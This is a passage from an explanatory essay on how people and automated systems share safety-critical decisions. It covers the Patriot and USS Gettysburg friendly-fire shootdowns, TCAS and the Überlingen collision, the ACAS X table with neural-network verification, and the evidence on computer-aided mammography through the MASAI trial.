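Without the tapes, the crew's version might have been accepted. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci then promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and nobody was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist also suggested that the Navy measure how crews perform under peak stress in simulated battles. Because the radar worked, only a test that included the crew could have exposed the problem beforehand.

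### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

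The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards the airfield. The board thought that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat in Iraq.

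The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons, so the operators were seeing the software's classification of the aircraft. With about a minute to decide, they sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

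A human crew was in the loop but had little information beyond what the computer had already used. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so a crew that treated the missing reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, with little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

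The IFF failure had more than one cause. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The board thought the transponder's power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The missile battery could send challenges in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

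The weight crews should have given the silence depends on how often friendly transponders fail to answer. If they fail 1% of the time, silence is about 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, but if they fail half the time, it is only twice as likely. Nobody has published the true rate for that week, but the Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", because Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The exercises had therefore produced evidence before the war that could have led crews to give silence less weight.

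American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the faulty transponder and said the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Others included the classification criteria, the rules themselves and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. Disciplining or replacing the crew will not prevent the next accident if a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft on a routine approach.

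Less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 that the software classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The AI Incident Database, which indexes The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. If so, a person again accepted a false alarm, but the published record does not show what the crew saw or how long they had to decide. The Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what went wrong in these incidents.

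### Automatic operation among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of friendly to enemy objects that the board rounds to 4,000 to 1.

At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones. The batteries did better, shooting down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but that was still one for every four or five missiles they engaged. With some 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of opportunities for a mistake, as the board pointed out, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to lead to a death.

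By the threshold formula, if the stakes are the same, the evidence needed to justify firing is 4,000 times stronger when friendly aircraft outnumber missiles 4,000 to 1 than when the two are equally common. Criteria broad enough for a mass attack will therefore be far too lenient when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles. A learned classifier trained and tuned on roughly equal numbers of missiles and aircraft will also be far too lenient there, unless its builders adjust the threshold for the place where it will operate.

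The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But in a heavy attack, a crew that stops to examine each track may let a missile through, which is why the designers had automated the process. More control would also have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had about a minute to decide and little other information. The board recognized this, and it criticized the common assumption that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars routinely shared their data. It found that the communication links were often missing and that a battery could be "very much alone".

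The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, called for two measures that did not depend on judging targets. One was an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and the other was a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. Either could have alerted the Tornado's crew that their transponder was not transmitting, and a procedure already existed for returning without a working transponder. The U.S. Army later said it had improved Patriot through changes to hardware, software and tactics.

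### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was protecting. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group that the carrier's aircraft had attacked that night. The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recount its findings at length. The two articles differ by about half an hour on when Gettysburg fired its first missile.

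Gettysburg's problems had begun well before that night. The ship had operated with the rest of the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or failing to match a reply to the right aircraft. Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, also failed repeatedly. The crew on duty did not know that IFF was not working.

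Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the night's strikes. The carrier launched the strikes at around 5 p.m. Greenwich time, and the Link 16 data link was down from about 6 until just after 9. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Commanders then told some of the strike aircraft to stay up and help defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all the aircraft had landed.

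Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage at about this time so that its own helicopter could land, and full coverage returned only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having radar problems. After this period of poor coverage, the crew saw aircraft that they did not expect and that were tagged "unknown".

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, Gettysburg fired at the first jet, which was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two crew members watched the missile, believing it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

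At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but didn't for almost five minutes, and the crew of Gettysburg missed or ignored other calls to cease fire. An immediate order might have come too late to stop the second missile, but the delay left the third jet at risk.

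The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. TWZ quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* gives the first adjective as "reasonable". The investigators accepted that faulty equipment and earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, but they found that he could have understood and reduced those problems, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake strongly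 enough. The admiral commanding American naval forces in the region wrote that he had also failed to assess the accumulated risk.

This is a stricter standard than the one Fogarty applied to Vincennes. He judged the captain by the information the captain had and used, much of which came from his crew's mistaken reports, and found that the captain had acted prudently. If Fogarty had considered all the data on board, including the altitude on the consoles, he might have reached a harsher verdict. The choice of standard affects any count of good and bad overrides, because the same decision can be reasonable under one standard and an error under the other.

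An unofficial reconstruction suggests that some of Gettysburg's crew also had information that correctly identified the jet. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. According to his unnamed sources, one operator had received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and another had recognized its radar signal and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer also writes that the ship's missile system will not fire at any aircraft that has given a valid encrypted reply. If so, faults in the IFF software disabled an automatic safeguard as well as misleading the crew. The Navy has not confirmed Eyer's account of what individual operators knew, but it has confirmed that the IFF problem affected other ships, and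 officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Investigators have not reported a role for automation in either case.

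### What a more accurate classifier would have changed

| | What the machine showed | What the crew believed | Who was wrong | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | A descending F-14 | The crew | Comparing spoken reports with the altitude on the console |
| Patriot, 2003 | An incoming missile | The same, at least in the Tornado case | The software, then the people who accepted its answer | A second, independent source of identity |
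| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft, with IFF data missing or out of date | Anti-ship cruise missiles | The crew, using faulty equipment | A warning that IFF had failed, and a voice check with the carrier |

A better classifier would have helped most with Patriot, where the first mistake was the software's and narrower criteria might have prevented it. Engineers could have tested for this weakness beforehand by running recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the software, with the IFF replies deleted, and counting how many it classified as missiles. Flights descending towards Kuwaiti air bases would have been an obvious set to include. A learned classifier might distinguish a descending jet from a missile more precisely than a broad written rule, but only if its training data included enough such flights.

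On Vincennes the data were already correct. A program that combined the climb, the civil code and the air corridor could have displayed "probable airliner", and with records of thousands of flights it could have shown the captain how often airliners stray three miles from the centre line. But an attacker could have fooled it by climbing, following a corridor and transmitting a civil code. Its output would also have been one more item on screens that the crew were not reading. Crowe suggested a much simpler change, which was to show "ascending" or "descending" beside each aircraft on the large display. A program could also have raised an alert when an operator labelled an aircraft an F-14 and Aegis held only a civil code for it.

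Whether a learned classifier would have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown depends on its inputs. One that relied on IFF and Link 16 would have failed along with them. If trained on data from ships with working equipment, it would have learned that friendly aircraft almost always reply, and it would have treated silence as strong evidence of a missile. A classifier that used speed, height and flight path might have recognized a jet on its landing approach, although the radar had only just returned to full coverage and would have provided little data. Either classifier would also have needed to account for the state of the ship's equipment. It could have estimated this by counting how many aircraft already known to be friendly had failed to reply in the past hour, and given less weight to silence as that number rose.

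## Aircraft collision avoidance, where the machine outranks the controller

An airline crew on course to hit another aircraft may have less than a minute to act, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But airline crews have a clear rule. If the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells them to climb, they must climb, even if an air traffic controller is telling them to descend. Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculated, and researchers have trained neural networks to approximate that table.

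### How TCAS chooses an order

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, as often as once a second when there is a threat. Each reply gives the aircraft's identity and altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. TCAS then estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest, a quantity called tau:

τ = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.2 miles a second (720 knots) have a τ of 35 seconds. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS gives a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", when τ falls to a limit that rises with altitude from 20 to 48 seconds. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At a second limit, which rises with altitude from 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS issues an order such as "climb, climb" if the aircraft will also be too close in altitude.

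*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses which order to give the pilot. TCAS projects both flight paths as straight lines and calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the mildest order in that direction that leaves enough. In one example, the aircraft need 400 feet of vertical separation. Forbidding a climb would leave too little, and a descent at 2,500 feet per minute would leave more than necessary, so TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

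If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. When one selects a climb, it sends a message that rules out a climb for the other. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS makes a collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews obey.

Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. This is so rare that nearly all TCAS orders concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, and crowded airspace near airports produces many unnecessary orders. In the 1990s, pilots disregarded most of the orders that told a climbing aircraft to descend or a descending one to climb, and the designers changed the rules so that the system would issue fewer of them.

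### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS units of the same model. In its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

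One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. He was working at two screens while also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning and had switched off the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict warning two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

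| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew obeys | TCAS: "climb"; the crew is starting to descend | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew obeys | | |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report |
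| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official duties on the flight had pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and the captain had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them about traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The crew did not take into account that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite command from its own TCAS.

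The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS orders, because no automatic link sent them to him and the Boeing's radio report coincided with a call from the Airbus.

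TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft told to climb had dropped more than 100 feet below the other. The designers had added this condition to prevent repeated reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, so the condition was never met.

The Tupolev crew had contradictory rules. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but forbade any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". Neither of the Tupolev's pilots had practised TCAS orders in a simulator or received a real one in flight.

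### The near-collision in Japan and the change of rule

Seventeen months earlier, in daylight and excellent visibility, a crew had also followed the controller instead of TCAS. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, a controller realized late that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging, and he told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. According to ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), the 747's pilot could see the other aircraft's vapour trail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and believed that the controller had considered the whole situation.

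Both aircraft descended, with a total of 677 people aboard. Last-second manoeuvres by both crews prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the 747. The bulletin puts the vertical gap at 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) gives a distance of 10 metres. Investigators calculated that if the 747 had obeyed TCAS, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two passed, well above the DC-10. They also found that at such speeds and heights, pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it is very close.

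The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS orders precedence over controllers' instructions, and the BFU made the same request in October 2002. ICAO changed the rule in November 2003, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. Engineers also revised TCAS so that version 7.1 can reverse its orders when one aircraft follows another down, as happened in both cases. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken order "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had answered by climbing or descending faster, with "level off, level off".

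### Why the machine has precedence

Swets and colleagues held that how people and machines share the work should depend on evidence about each setting. The case for TCAS is strong partly because its task is narrow. It must determine whether two aircraft will come too close and which way each should go, and nearly everything it needs is in their distances, altitudes and speeds. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, also had to judge what an aircraft was and what its pilot intended. TCAS also has fresher data than the controller, whose radar picture may be several seconds old. The BFU wrote that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

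A false collision alarm does little harm, since a needless order usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work. A lenient threshold for issuing orders therefore makes more sense here than it does for Patriot, where a needless launch may kill a friendly crew.

Coordination is a further reason to follow the machine's order, and one that did not arise in Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas. Suppose that each crew independently reversed its order in one encounter in ten. In 18% of encounters (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), exactly one crew would do so, and both aircraft would go the same way. A pilot may have good reasons for an override and still cause a collision, because the other crew cannot know about them. Controllers could also coordinate both aircraft, but they would have to speak to each crew in turn, with seconds left.

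Pilots may still disregard an order if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Seeing the other aircraft no longer justifies disregarding an order, though German guidance allowed this before Überlingen. The clearest exception is a warning that the ground is close, which took priority over TCAS even in the Tupolev's manual. Like Meehl's broken leg, it is a decisive fact that the crew can verify. The designers built some such exceptions into TCAS itself. It gives no order to descend when the aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground, and it can withhold an order to climb if the aircraft lacks the power.

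TCAS's precedence over the controller helps only when TCAS issues an order. It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, and it issues no orders below about 1,000 feet. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS performed as intended when an American Eagle jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025.

### A calculated table in place of written rules

TCAS's rules became hard to improve because a small change to one could affect collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that were difficult to predict. The developers of ACAS X instead described the problem mathematically and had a computer find the best action for each situation.

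The version for airliners describes a situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous order. A probability model describes what could happen next. The other aircraft may speed up or slow down its climb or descent at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The developers then assigned a large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an order. The total expected cost *C* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

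*C*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *C*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best action *a′* from there. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear which situations are collisions, and works backwards one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, fills a table with the cost of every action in every situation.

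The calculation takes into account that an order can wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision carries 10,000 penalty points and an order carries 1. Giving an order now leaves a collision risk of 0.1%, for an expected penalty of 10 + 1 = 11. Never giving one leaves a risk of 0.3%, for a penalty of 30. Waiting a moment leaves a risk of 0.102%, but half the time the danger passes and no order is needed, so the penalty is 10.2 + 0.5 = 10.7, which makes waiting the best choice. In the real table, waiting is also the best action when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude and there is still time to wait until it is clear which will be higher.

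In flight, ACAS X cannot determine the exact situation because its sensors are imperfect. For each action, it averages the penalties across several possible situations, weighted by their probability, and chooses the action with the lowest average.

This is optimisation rather than learning, because the table is computed from a model and a set of penalties that people chose, not from examples of correct answers. Data still influenced the table indirectly, because over 15 months the developers repeatedly ran the system on simulated encounters derived from radar records and adjusted it based on the results.

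The table takes up a lot of computer memory, so researchers trained smaller neural networks on its entries to reproduce its values. Because the networks learn from examples, they can differ from the table in places that nobody has checked.

### Testing on simulated encounters

Near-collisions are rare, and staging them in large numbers would be too dangerous, so most testing uses simulated ones. The developers of ACAS X fitted an encounter model to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The model generates a realistic starting position and speed for each aircraft, then the moment-to-moment changes that follow. It preserves relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

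The tests count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure of safety is

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A ratio of 0.1 means that near-collisions are a tenth as common with the system as without it, including any that the system causes. Random simulation takes many runs to measure the rate of any rare failure. If a near-collision happens in one encounter in a billion, it takes billions. Testers can reduce the number by making dangerous encounters, for example, 1,000 times more common in the simulation and counting each resulting near-collision as a thousandth of one.

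Testers also look for weaknesses in TCAS directly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, with speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond the usual range. This gives some protection against distribution shift, at least for the quantities the testers thought to vary.

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, controls the random events in the simulator, such as sensor noise and the pilots' reactions, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a near-collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the score for each step as the logarithm of its probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest total. Ten successive events with a probability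 of ½ each (about 1 in 1,000 together) would score higher than a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports such searches on prototypes of ACAS X, with two and three aircraft, and comparisons with TCAS. The testers gave the developers the results while the design could still change. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not that no failures exist, and any failure it finds is only as realistic as the simulator.

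Developers checked the simulations with test flights. Crews flew 279 scripted encounters using the airliner version, and the developers used the results to correct both the system and their models. A further nine months of flights across the United States showed that the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes. Monitoring continues in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an order, so regulators can study real alarms as well as simulated ones.

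### Proofs about the table and the networks

A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that no simulation has tried. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used proofs to check the ACAS X table in 2015. They assumed that the other aircraft flies steadily and that the pilot obeys within stated limits, and worked out formulas for when an order keeps the two aircraft safely apart. They proved the formulas with theorem-proving software, then compared them with a prototype of the table and found places where the table's advice conflicted with the formulas. Developers can investigate these conflicts, though not every conflict is dangerous, because a later order may still correct the problem.

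Neural networks are harder to analyse. The networks in question consist of weighted sums and a simple switch, max(0, *x*), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. When every switch is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. A program can prove that the network has a desired property by checking that no combination of switch settings violates it.

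For example, suppose a tiny network calculates *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and the property to check is that *y* is never more than 1. If both max terms are positive, *y* is exactly 1. If only the first is positive, *y* equals *x*, which is between 0 and 1. If neither is positive, *y* is 0. The second term can't be positive alone, because *x* would have to be above 1 but not above 0. No case breaks the property, so it holds for every input.

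The number of combinations doubles with each switch. A network with 300 switches has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a major obstacle. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a method that avoids much of the work. It temporarily allows the values going into and out of a switch to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a switch into its on and off cases only when it has to. The method could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

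The test case for Reluplex was a set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, which can order turns. One of the properties it proved concerns another aircraft almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds, the networks never rate "no warning" as the best choice. In symbols, with *D* for that range and *N* for the cost that a network assigns:

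for every *x* in *D*, *N*(*x*, no warning) > min *N*(*x*, *a*)

The minimum is over all the available actions *a*, so some other action always has a lower cost than giving no warning.

This guarantees some warning, but proving that the drone will turn the right way would need a separate property. The proof also takes the network's inputs as given. If a sensor places the other aircraft well off to one side when it is straight ahead, the input lies outside *D* and the guarantee does not apply. The proof does not cover a pilot who ignores the order, or a mistake in the model behind the table, which the network would reproduce. At Überlingen the initial orders were sound, so a proof about TCAS's advice would not have prevented the collision.

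### What regulators have approved

Regulators have approved the calculated table for airliners. After extensive simulations, ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced standards for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, from November 2022. European Union rules (2025) require large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), none of the forthcoming versions, including ACAS Xu, was approved for European airspace in April 2025. The learned networks checked with Reluplex therefore remained prototypes, even though they were only meant to copy a table.

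The approval process suits a fixed, published rule. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers agree on a standard that includes the program code, and outside groups often run their own evaluations. Authorities then approve the equipment, its installation on each type of aircraft, and the training. A trained network could go through the same steps if its weights stayed fixed, but reviewers would have to rely on tests and proofs instead of looking up entries in a table. Katz and colleagues also warn that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, without a table, are often brittle and need careful tuning.

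*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends this verification method to convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognize images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the method could work on real systems. An engineer can define an aircraft that is "straight ahead and approaching" with a few limits on distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a tumour or a gun. A proof can establish that small changes to a particular image will not alter the network's answer, but testing is still needed to check whether that answer was right.

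## Reading mammograms, from early software to randomised trials

Breast-cancer screening has produced the largest tests of whether an image detector's answers are right. Radiologists read millions of mammograms a year, fewer than one in a hundred of which leads to a cancer diagnosis, and most of the cancers they miss are diagnosed within a few years. Software has marked suspicious spots for them since 1998. The first generation was widely used in the United States before large studies found no benefit. Newer systems are learned detectors, one of which has been tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

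### Computer-aided detection

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, the first commercial system for computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms. The radiologist read the films unaided, then switched on the software's marks and looked again at those places. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how the system combined written rules with learning. To find tiny calcium deposits, it drew a triangle wherever at least three points above a set brightness lay close together. Masses vary too much in shape for a fixed template, so for these it used a neural network trained on hundreds of mammograms with known outcomes.

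The FDA (1998) announced that radiologists using ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system, found almost 88 of every 100 cancers instead of about 80. These figures came from the manufacturer's studies. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. Radiologists used CAD for under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 for 74% of those in the Medicare population. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

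In 2007 Joshua Fenton's team compared 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted ImageChecker. At those seven, the hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. Biopsies increased by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per thousand mammograms barely changed. If both rate increases are taken at face value, the software added alarms for 3.6% of women with cancer and 3.0% of women without it, so the extra alarms had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, compared with 1 for recalling extra women at random.

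Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) then repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. The study covered 1.6 million mammograms, according to Yee (2011) in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, and again linked CAD to more false alarms without better detection of invasive cancers.

These results might still have reflected the radiologists' inexperience with CAD and their use of mostly film mammograms, so Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The hit rate was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the hit rate was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues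 advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. But it fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which radiologists were more likely to miss a visible abnormality if the software had left it unmarked.

### Why the early evidence misled

The early studies measured whether the software marked cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to the marks. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected earlier mammograms of women whose cancer radiologists had found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these earlier images should have led to a recall, and the software correctly marked 89 of them. If the original radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their hit rate would have risen from 79% to 95%. Burhenne called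 this gain only potential because those radiologists had never seen the marks.

Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised the hit rate by a fifth, as its supporters hoped, it would find about one extra cancer per thousand women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who sees that many false marks has good reason to ignore most marks, including some correct ones.

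Burhenne also looked for extra false alarms and found no significant increase in recalls, but that check covered only 14 radiologists. At the seven facilities Fenton studied, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms. Fenton later wrote in a commentary, adapted by the medical news site MDedge, that society should withhold broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies prove they work in practice.

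### From marks to a score

Modern systems use neural networks trained on far more images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by the German company Vara. Its developers used more than two million images, which they labelled as normal, benign or malignant from radiologists' reports and biopsies. They confirmed the normal labels using the results of later screenings. The system scores each image, then combines these scores with those from any earlier mammograms into one number between 0 and 1 for the whole examination.

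A clinic can use a detection system's score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara system to score each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas.

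### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a random number generator assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers, and any difference in results too large to be chance must come from how the radiologists read the images. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

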